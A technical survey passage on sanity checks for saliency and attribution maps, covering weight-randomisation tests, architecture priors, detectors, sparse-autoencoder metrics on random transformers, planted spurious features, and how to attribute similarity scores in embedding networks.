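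When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and then stayed at about 0.4. For comparison, they multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors, producing maps that shared only the input. These maps had an average correlation of 0.424, so the similarity that remained after randomisation was about what the input alone would produce. When they kept the signs and included all pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

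They also point out that the sum of the attributions approached zero as the weights became random, because the network no longer gave the original class a high score. Rescaling the map for display hides this change.

Sundararajan and Taly did not claim to show that Integrated Gradients is trustworthy, and they agreed that people see the pictures rather than the numbers. In their later paper, Adebayo and colleagues added the signed correlation, SSIM and HOG, and reached different conclusions for different methods. The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The signed attributions depend on the weights, but a heat map that shows only their size can hide this.

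A linear model shows the same thing exactly. For f(x) = w · x, the gradient is w at every point on the path from the baseline x′ to the input, so Integrated Gradients gives

(x − x′) ⊙ w

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* gives half this value because its calculation wrongly multiplies the gradient by the position α along the path. The attributions would then add up to half of f(x) − f(x′), which violates completeness. The error doesn't affect the argument. If w is random, the gradient map is pure noise, while Integrated Gradients returns a noisy copy of the input.

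Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by (x − x′). They applied Integrated Gradients to an Inception network with and without this factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the ordinary maps. But removing the factor also means that the attributions no longer add up to the change in the score. They recommend drawing both versions to see how much of a map comes from the input.

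The effect is much weaker for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the cascade on BERT, a transformer language model, after training it to classify film reviews. For both versions of Integrated Gradients, the new attributions typically had a cosine similarity close to zero with the original ones. Each word enters the network as a long vector, and the explanation adds up the attributions of all the vector's entries. Positive and negative values can cancel in this sum, and the vectors don't form a recognisable picture, so the method's explanations can change on text even when they keep their appearance on photographs.

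### Why an untrained network outlines edges

Multiplication by the input can't explain why even a plain gradient sometimes looks like an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues therefore analysed a very small convolutional network. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter w over a grey image x, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results:

S(x) = Σₚ_q ReLU(z(p, q)), where z(p, q) = Σₖₗ w(k, l) · x(p + k, q + l)

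and k and l each take the values −1, 0 and 1. To find the derivative for the pixel at (i, j), note that this pixel affects only the nine filter positions that cover it. At position (i − k, j − l), the filter multiplies the pixel by w(k, l). That position contributes to the derivative only if its ReLU is active. Let a(p, q) be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Then

∂S/∂x(i, j) = Σₖₗ w(k, l) · a(i − k, j − l)

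The pixel's brightness doesn't appear in this formula. For a given filter, the derivative depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around the pixel are active. In an evenly lit region, all nine receive the same input, so they are all active or all inactive, and the derivative is the same at every pixel. Near an edge, some may be active and others not, which gives a different value.

A single row of pixels is enough to show this. The filter has weights 2, −3 and 2, and the row continues unchanged on both sides.

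| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both the dark and the bright region and changes only around the edge. Training did not cause this, since any weights that switch off a ReLU there would make the gradient change. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, every ReLU would be active, so the gradient would be 3 everywhere and would not show the edge.

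Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers, but the example has no negative signals for Guided Backpropagation to remove. The network adds up its ReLUs, so the signal reaching each of them from above is always 1, and Guided Backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient. The example therefore cannot explain why the two methods behaved so differently on Inception v3. Explaining that requires a network with later weights of both signs, like the random networks that Nie and colleagues analysed.

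### Architecture as a prior

An untrained network already treats some image patterns differently from others because of its architecture, a built-in preference that researchers call a prior. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) studied units that apply one filter across a region, square the results and add them up. They proved that with almost any filter, including a random one, such a unit gives its strongest response, or very nearly its strongest, to a regular wave pattern at the filter's strongest frequency, and that shifting the pattern changes the response little.

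These built-in responses are useful for recognising objects. Saxe and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of random filters, using greyscale versions of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes. The best network with random filters reached 53.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.5 per cent for the best trained network and 28.2 per cent for a classifier that used the raw pixels. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) used randomly initialised convolutional networks to remove noise from pictures and fill in missing parts, without learning from a collection of images.

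Even an untrained network can locate objects. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up the final feature maps of a ResNet-50 and drew a box around the cells with above-average values. They counted a box as correct if it overlapped enough with one drawn by a person. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes for ImageNet and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
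|---|---|---|
| Box around the whole image | 38.8 | 19.1 |
| Sum of feature maps, untrained | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| Sum of feature maps, trained | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| CAM, untrained | 33.8 | 26.0 |
| CAM, trained | 52.9 | 50.0 |

Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds usually have less texture than objects, so more of the ReLUs there are inactive. When they replaced the ReLUs with sigmoid units, the untrained network's score on the bird photographs fell from 41.8 to 22.6 per cent. Networks with fewer layers also did worse. A vision transformer depended much more on training. It scored 50.9 per cent on ImageNet with training and 40.5 per cent without, which is little better than the score for a box around the whole image.

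These results weaken the case for judging a map by whether it locates the object, because a convolutional network that has learned nothing can produce a map that locates it. They also fit the result for Grad-CAM. CAM does much worse than the plain sum when its class weights are random, and Grad-CAM uses the same weights at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, so randomising them should change the Grad-CAM map.

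In their workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues conjectured that many explanations mostly reflect the lower layers of a network, where architecture has a strong influence even without training. The later paper concludes that a map that ignores the trained weights may still depend on the architecture and so provide information about the architecture's prior, but that people should use such a map only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. That rules out, for example, checking whether a particular trained classifier relies on a watermark.

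### Object detectors

An object detector finds several objects in one image, gives each a class and draws a box around it. An explanation can therefore concern a class score or one of a box's coordinates. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied both randomisation tests to object detectors. They used Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad.

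For the weight test, they randomised three detectors from the last layers downwards and examined 15 images. They judged the maps on six visual criteria, such as whether a fully random detector still gave an outline of edges or still highlighted only the object in question. The highest score, 7, means that the maps depend strongly on the weights. Adding SmoothGrad did not change the scores.

| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
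|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Faster R-CNN scored badly with Guided Backpropagation because its maps turned into a checkerboard pattern as the weights became random. The pattern also produced misleadingly high SSIM scores even though it had moved across the image.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that whether a detector can be explained depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. The scores only partly support this, since the choice of method made a difference of 4 points for Faster R-CNN. The result for EfficientDet-D0 also has a simpler explanation. This detector has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation never applies its special rule and becomes the plain gradient, which had passed the original tests. A method with a known fault can therefore pass on a new architecture because it has become a different method.

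For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues used an SSD detector with a VGG16 backbone and sonar images of marine debris. They trained one version on the true labels and another on random classes and distorted bounding boxes. The two versions produced different attribution maps, but for some objects the maps differed only in texture and strength. They therefore suggest testing each class separately.

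In its discussion of the weight test, the paper says that all the methods pass, which is inconsistent with its conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 gives explanations that pass both tests. The label test used only the SSD detector, so the paper has no evidence of how EfficientDet-D0 would do on it. The paper does show, on a small number of images, that the outcome for a single method can vary greatly between networks.

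### Other kinds of explanation

Researchers now routinely run the cascading test on new methods. Jeanneret and colleagues applied it to HiT, their own transformer for image classification, and found that the maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised.

The same comparison has also exposed problems with explanations other than heat maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few features. People hope these features will correspond to recognisable concepts. A language model describes the text that activates a feature, and the feature's score measures how well that description predicts where else the feature will be active.

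Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In the larger models, the features' interpretability scores were often similar for the trained and random versions. When they gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. A consistent vector for each word was therefore enough to produce features that looked interpretable.

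The features themselves differed between the random and trained models, but the score failed to capture this. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making comparison with a random network a standard statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which an uncorrected analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's demonstration, a simple classifier used the activations of an untrained BERT to predict, with some success, whether film reviews were positive. The paper recommends testing whether a result is stronger in the trained network than in random ones, and by how much, instead of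 only whether it beats chance. It also suggests comparisons with networks that are random in one block or only partly trained, because comparison with a fully random network can't show which part of the architecture or which stage of training produced the result.

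## What passing or failing a check shows

How much a map changes when the weights are randomized depends on the images, the measure of similarity, the order in which the layers are randomized and the architecture, as well as on the explanation method. Other tests of explanations avoid some of these problems but have their own.

### Images with one object

An MNIST picture contains a single digit on an empty background. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld point out that the correct map for a network trained on such pictures marks the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, since the background is empty. A perfectly accurate method would then give similar maps for both networks, and the similarity would not show that the method ignores the weights. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, so they could have the same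 effect.

Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so a comparison on one task can't separate the two influences. They therefore designed three tasks in which a trained network should mark something that a random network has no reason to single out:

- About half of the pictures showed only half a digit, and the network had to tell these from the complete ones.
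- Each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to identify the digit and another the added shape, each with 99 per cent accuracy.
- Each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only one of the two objects determined the label. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy.

Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, passed on all three tasks. In the third task, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while a random network's map marked both photographs. The plain gradient passed too, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

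These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. They don't show that its maps are class-specific, because Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks rather than different classes in one network. Nie and colleagues' finding that the maps hardly change with the class therefore still stands.

### Two tests with opposite rankings

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, compared the weight test with an occlusion test. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which had done badly in the weight test. They used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For the occlusion test, they blurred, one by one, the 30 patches with the highest average attribution and recorded how far the class probability fell.

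Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in the occlusion test, but worse in the weight test. Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the results differ.

The first is that noise lowers the similarity between maps. Within a small window, SSIM compares two maps A and B by

(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

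where μ is a mean, σ² a variance, σ_AB the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose that the means are equal, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6. The first factor is then 1, and the similarity is about 1.2/2 = 0.6. Adding independent noise with a variance of 3 to each map raises both variances to 4 but leaves the covariance at 0.6. The similarity falls to about 1.2/8 = 0.15, and the method now seems far more sensitive to the weights, although the maps still share the same content.

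Binder and colleagues prove that, if the covariance between two maps can't be negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for two maps of random numbers. They prove corresponding results for rank correlation and for a normalised squared distance. On the distance measure, two unrelated maps with an average value of zero score 2, and they found that the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2. A score near 2 can't show whether these methods' maps changed completely because they depend on the weights or because they are noisy.

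The second reason is that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If the earlier layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, so an accurate map leaves the grass blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP maps still marked the outlines of a fish and a golf ball, but not the grass or the surface of a lake.

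Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose that a unit with random weights receives two groups of inputs, and every value in the large group is at least K times every value in the small group. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group contributes more is at most

1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K / √r)

where r is the number of small inputs divided by the number of large ones. With K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3 per cent. With nine times as many small inputs as large ones, it is about 9 per cent. The theorem covers only one unit, and the large group's total is as likely to be negative as positive. It therefore explains why the same regions stand out in a map of absolute values, but not why their signs should stay the same.

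Residual connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last block of a ResNet-34, the residual connection carried the earlier features past the random layer, so the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones. The LRP map also stayed almost the same, as a faithful map should when the network's behaviour has hardly changed.

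These arguments show that a faithful map need not change completely, but they do not show that the occlusion ranking is right. In a photograph with one object, covering the object will usually lower the probability of its class, so a map that outlines objects without regard to the class can do well on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues accept that this test is imperfect, since covering part of an image makes it less plausible and the results depend on what replaces the covered part. They conclude that people should use the weight test only to decide whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

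### Other ways to randomise and compare

Kokhlikyan and colleagues, who found that Integrated Gradients kept the structure of photographs but not of text, also found evidence that the random network can be a poor comparison. They measured infidelity, which is high when attributions poorly predict the effects of changes to the input. For Integrated Gradients on Inception, it rose from 2.8 to about 12.7 million partway through the cascade, while on BERT it stayed close to zero. They suggest that random weights made Inception's output vary much less smoothly, and note that this depends on how one draws the weights. A map may therefore change because randomization made the network unusually erratic, as well as because it removed what the network had learned.

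Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two new versions of the weight test, which researchers now often call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages the maps of N slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them:

SSIM((1/N) Σ e(x + noise), (1/N) Σ ê(x + noise))

Here e is the map from the trained network and ê is the map from the randomised one. Hedström and colleagues recommend N = 50, because larger values changed the results little. On ImageNet, the averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad look much less sensitive to the weights, while Guided Backpropagation and z-plus LRP hardly changed. The largest gap between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that averaging can remove accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

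The maps of all the methods, including Guided Backpropagation and z-plus LRP, also changed more when Hedström and colleagues randomised the layers from first to last instead of last to first. Accuracy fell to chance after the first step in both orders, so a greater loss of accuracy cannot explain the difference.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is random:

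(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), where ξ(e) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy ξ is calculated from a histogram of the map's values with 100 bins, where pᵢ is the share of values in bin i. For example, a map with 90 per cent of its values in one bin and 10 per cent in another has an entropy of 0.325. If randomisation spreads the values evenly over the two bins, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the score is 1.13.

Efficient MPRT ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. But the entropy doesn't depend on where the values are, so moving every bright pixel from the dog to the grass would leave it unchanged. A map that is already noisy with trained weights also can't gain as much complexity. Efficient MPRT may therefore be biased towards clean maps, just as SSIM is biased towards noisy ones.

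No method did best on every network and dataset. As a control, Hedström and colleagues also scored maps of random numbers. These ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still ranked above epsilon-rule LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests by whether their results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages over 16 settings were 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original MPRT. The new tests are slightly more reliable, but the differences are too small to settle the ranking.

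### What a pass or a failure means

Failing a check still counts against a method for particular uses. If a map stays the same when the last layers lose their learned weights, it can't help anyone detect that loss, whatever the reason for the similarity. But the method may be useful for locating objects.

A pass shows only that the map is sensitive to the weights. A random number generator seeded with the weights could produce a completely different map after every change, and the map would explain nothing. The maps from all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if the only requirement is that the map changes.

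*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate science, treats the test as one part of a broader evaluation. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) combines Efficient MPRT with a "random logit" test, which compares the maps for two classes in the same network and can detect maps that depend on the weights but not on the class. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes a complete change as the desirable result, despite the objections of Binder and colleagues.

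### Deleting features and retraining

Deletion tests, such as the occlusion test that Binder and colleagues used, change the input rather than the network. The altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, cite a study in which such tests ranked explanation methods inconsistently.

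The results also depend on how the network handles missing information. BERT was trained to fill in masked words, but a convolutional classifier may not have been trained on images with grey squares, and its filters can respond to the square's edges. Two maps of equal quality can therefore get different scores on the two networks.

Remove-and-retrain tests, which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, deal with the problem of unfamiliar inputs. Researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, train a new network on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network is familiar with the gaps, but it is a different network from the one being explained.

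Suppose a bird's beak and its wing are each enough to identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. A faithful map marks the beak. When the beak is removed, the new network learns to use the wing and stays just as accurate, so the test suggests that the map was wrong. The gap can also reveal the species if it has the shape of the object. How well the new network uses these clues depends on its architecture and training.

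### Planted evidence

Researchers can also create a fault on purpose and check whether the explanation reveals it. In their 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network chose the animal paired with that type of background 97 per cent of the time, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

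They compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, but below 0.08 for two variants of SmoothGrad. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a second standard, but this result is weaker than it looks because that standard was each method's own map of the empty background. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies under noise, scored 0.98 on the second standard and 0.075 on the first.

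The first standard also has a problem, because the network's success on empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough for a correct answer, but not that the network ignored the animals when they were present. If it used both, a faithful map should mark some of the animal. Researchers therefore have to check what each network learned from the planted evidence, since another architecture might rely on it less.

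Other faults were harder to see in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10 per cent of the training images the wrong label and compared the maps for these images with maps from a network that had learned the right label. The maps were similar, with an SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99, so they could hardly help anyone find the mislabelled images.

Maps of clothing from Fashion-MNIST also looked similar whether the network had trained on clothing or on digits. For gradient maps, the SSIM was 0.70, but the rank correlation was almost zero. Maps can therefore look alike even when their pixel rankings are almost uncorrelated.

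Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw the network's predictions and a map from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
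| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

These median ratings suggest that people can recognise a bad network, but most who rejected the wrongly labelled network did so because of its predictions. For the network that relied on the background, most people noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it.

### Faults that nobody is looking for

Someone who checks a classifier may not know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if making the same change to other images caused it to switch to that class more than 85 per cent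 of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

The table gives the average SSIM for networks that estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, with the tag as the planted signal.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image: map and ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
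| Normal network, tagged image: map and ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided Backpropagation marked the tag best when the network used it, but it also marked the tag most when the network did not. A high score in the first row is therefore weak evidence on its own. All four methods gave such false alarms, and none reliably revealed that a network depended on the blurred background.

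The last row represents someone who doesn't know about the tag and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault to this person. Three of the methods have a similarity below 0.4, which means that the faulty network's maps looked rather different from the normal one's, so their numbers don't directly show this. But an ordinary image has no tag to highlight, and a person with only the faulty network has no normal map for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, compares explanations differently and argues that some of them may reveal unknown signals.

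The 2022 paper also includes a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some participants saw SmoothGrad explanations, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some saw the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. Others saw only the predictions. Without a warning about possible false signals, participants gave the faulty networks a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. With a warning, the rating fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two explanations.

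The study supports using explanations to check a specific suspicion. If someone suspects that a model relies on a tag, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking images that contain the tag and examining the explanations for the class it might favour. Because of the false alarms, one should also add and remove the tag to see whether the prediction changes.

### Rankings on convolutional networks and transformers

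Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested some of the same methods on both kinds of architecture. A small convolutional network learned to tell circles from squares, and TinyBERT, a two-layer transformer, learned to recognise sentences that contained "apple" or "banana". The paper asks whether explanations merely justify the output, which it calls explanatory inversion, and measures this with the score

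IS = √((R² + (1 − F)²) / 2)

F is high when the features with large attributions are those whose removal changes the output. R is the correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when one alters that feature. A lower R is supposed to be better, but this is questionable because a faithful attribution should often change when the output does.

Tan and colleagues then added a misleading feature to the test data only. Every square received a bright pixel in the top left corner, and most of the sentences with "apple" or "banana" received an extra word such as "peach". The table gives the inversion scores as percentages.

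| Method | Convolutional network | TinyBERT | Increase with added feature, convolutional network | Increase with added feature, TinyBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 44.0 | 62.3 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| SHAP | 46.4 | 60.9 | 16.5 | 10.0 |
| LIME | 53.8 | 58.0 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

Tan and colleagues take the increases as evidence that explanations credit features that merely accompany an output. They assume the networks ignore the added features because they never learned to use them. But Integrated Gradients receives only one image and the network, so it has no information about whether the pixel accompanies squares in other images. If it marks the pixel, the network's output must respond to the pixel somewhere between the baseline and the image. The attribution may therefore correctly show how the network reacts to an unfamiliar input.

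The scores are more useful for comparing how the methods rank on each network. Integrated Gradients did best on the convolutional network and worst on TinyBERT, and LIME did the opposite. The order also reverses on F alone, so the doubtful part of the score did not cause the reversal. However, ranking the methods by the increases gives the same order on both networks, so whether the ranking carries over depends on the measure.

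The tasks differed as well as the architectures, so the reversal could have come from the data. A clearer comparison would train both kinds of network on the same images and use the same definition of a removed feature. Even then, the ranking might not apply to other transformers. In deletion tests by Achtibat and colleagues, rollout did better than gradient times input on a vision transformer but worse than random attributions on the language model LLaMA 2.

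## Explaining a similarity score instead of a class score

An embedding network, or encoder, turns an input into a vector, called its embedding, without assigning the input to a class. A face recognition system can embed a new photograph and find the closest stored embedding, and a search engine can do the same with a question and a set of documents. Both can handle people or documents that were not in the training data.

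What counts as "closest" depends on the measure. Three are common for two embeddings z and z′:

- the dot product, z · z′
- cosine similarity, z · z′ / (|z| |z′|), which is the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1
- squared Euclidean distance, |z − z′|²

Many encoders learn from triplets. Each triplet has an anchor image a, a positive image p that shows the same kind of thing, and a negative image n that shows something else. With D for the squared distance between two embeddings and δ for a fixed margin, the triplet loss is

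max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + δ, 0)

The loss is zero once the negative image is farther from the anchor than the positive one by at least δ.

This training constrains only the distances between embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings together changes their coordinates but none of the three measures, so a single coordinate has no agreed meaning, unlike the score for a class such as "goldfish". A match also usually depends on many coordinates. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) examined 1,000 pairs of matching images in a face recognition network and found that the ten coordinates that contributed most supplied less than 30 per cent of the similarity on average.

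Someone who wants an attribution map must therefore choose another number to explain. Researchers have tried the training loss, the embedding as a whole and the similarity of two inputs.

### The training loss as the target

In *Adapting Grad-CAM for Embedding Networks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) used the triplet loss in place of Grad-CAM's usual class score. They trained a ResNet-50 to embed photographs of 100 bird species and tested the maps on 100 other species. For each training image, they sampled 50 triplets with a loss above zero, averaged Grad-CAM's weights over the triplets and kept only the 50 of 2,048 feature maps with the highest weights.

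A new image has no label, so it can't be matched with positive and negative partners. Chen and colleagues therefore found the training image with the closest embedding and applied that image's stored weights to the new image's feature maps. They reasoned that if both images show birds with red heads, the same feature maps should respond.

The table shows the share of each map that fell inside a box around the bird. A uniform map scored 0.543.

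| Weights from | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| One triplet | 0.615 | 0.772 |
| 50 triplets | 0.643 | 0.767 |
| 50 triplets, top 50 feature maps | 0.760 | 0.776 |

Averaging over triplets helped much less than dropping most of the feature maps. Grad-CAM++, which in practice removes negative gradients, did well with a single triplet. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing negative weights.

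It is unclear why these particular weights should be removed. Unlike a class score, which is high when the network recognises the class, a loss is high when the network does badly. The published formula uses the gradient of the loss without reversing its sign, so, taken literally, it gives a positive weight to a feature map that would make the comparison worse if it were stronger.

The result also depends on which triplets are sampled. Chen and colleagues tried the difference D(a, p) − D(a, n) as the target and found it significantly less accurate than the loss. But the two have the same gradient whenever the loss is above zero, so the gap in accuracy probably came from triplets whose loss was zero.

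Even if the weights are right, such a map no longer explains an individual decision, because the weights come from a different image and summarise 50 comparisons with other training images. The map of a new bird stays the same whichever photograph the system compares it with, so it can't show why the system matched one photograph rather than another. At most, it shows what usually affects the training loss for images of this kind.

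### The embedding as the target

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, need neither labels nor a second image. For an input x with embedding f(x), they explain the function

g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃)

where f(x) stays constant and x̃ is the input that the attribution method varies. Each coordinate of the embedding counts in proportion to its value, so inactive coordinates drop out. If the attribution method is linear and has completeness, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do, the attributions add up to |f(x)|² minus a baseline value.

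For example, let the encoder multiply its input by a matrix W with columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so that f(x) = (x₁ + x₂, x₂). The input (2, 1) has the embedding (3, 1), and g(x̃) = 3x̃₁ + 4x̃₂. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the attributions (6, 4), which add up to 3² + 1² = 10.

*Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (Bachhawat, 2024) introduces EmbeddingCAM, which applies Grad-CAM to the dot product z · p. Here z is the embedding before normalisation and p is a fixed vector of length 1, called a proxy. To get p, one can scale either the average embedding of a class or the image's own embedding to length 1. If z is a list of class scores and p has a 1 for one class and zeros elsewhere, the method becomes ordinary Grad-CAM.

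The dot product z · p equals |z| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. With the image's own embedding as the proxy, the angle is zero and the map explains only |z|, the length of the embedding. Length is an odd thing to explain for a network that compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which ignores it. Crabbé and van der Schaar's attributions, which add up to the squared length, have the same drawback for such networks. Normalising the embedding first does not help a gradient method, because an embedding's similarity to itself is then 1, the maximum, where the gradient is zero.

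On the same bird photographs, Bachhawat reports box scores of 0.776 with the image's own embedding and 0.789 with the class average, without using triplets or stored weights. A uniform map scored 0.522 in these tests and 0.543 in those of Chen and colleagues, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, maps of a training loss, of an embedding's length and of its agreement with a class all placed about three quarters of their attribution inside the box. These scores show that all three methods locate the birds, but not whether any of them explains a match.

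### The similarity of two images as the target

A match concerns two images, so the most direct target is their similarity. If the encoder ends in global average pooling, the cosine similarity divides exactly among the cells of one image's last feature maps. Let A(i, j) be the vector of all feature map values in row i and column j, and Z the number of cells. As Stylianou and colleagues show,

cos(z, z′) = Σᵢⱼ A(i, j) · z′ / (Z |z| |z′|)

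The method is class activation mapping with the other image's embedding in place of the class weights. For an encoder with max pooling, it assigns each feature map's maximum to the cell it came from and zero to the other cells. In one example, two photographs of different hotel rooms had similar embeddings, and the maps highlighted the light fixtures mounted on the headboard in each photograph.

Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, extended the idea to encoders with fully connected layers after the convolutions. If u(i, j) is what one cell adds to the embedding and b is the combined effect of the biases, then

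z · z′ = (Σᵢⱼ u(i, j) + b) · (Σₖₗ u′(k, l) + b′)

Multiplying this out gives a term for every pair of cells, terms that combine the cells of one image with the bias of the other, and a constant, b · b′. Zhu and colleagues drew the maps with and without the cell-bias terms. Without them, the maps located birds better (50.6 per cent of boxes were correct, compared with 44.9 per cent) but accounted for less of the similarity.

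### Length, angle and distance

Both of these methods divide by the lengths of the embeddings but treat those lengths as constants. The gradient of the cosine also accounts for how changing an input changes the length of its embedding.

The embedding z = (3, 4) has length 5 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reference (1, 0). The gradient of the cosine with respect to z is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input gives (0.384, −0.384). These values sum to zero, as they do for any function that doesn't depend on the scale of its input. If the length is held fixed at 5 when taking the gradient, the result is (0.6, 0), which sums to the similarity.

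| Attribution of the cosine | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, length held fixed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Removing one coordinate at a time | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

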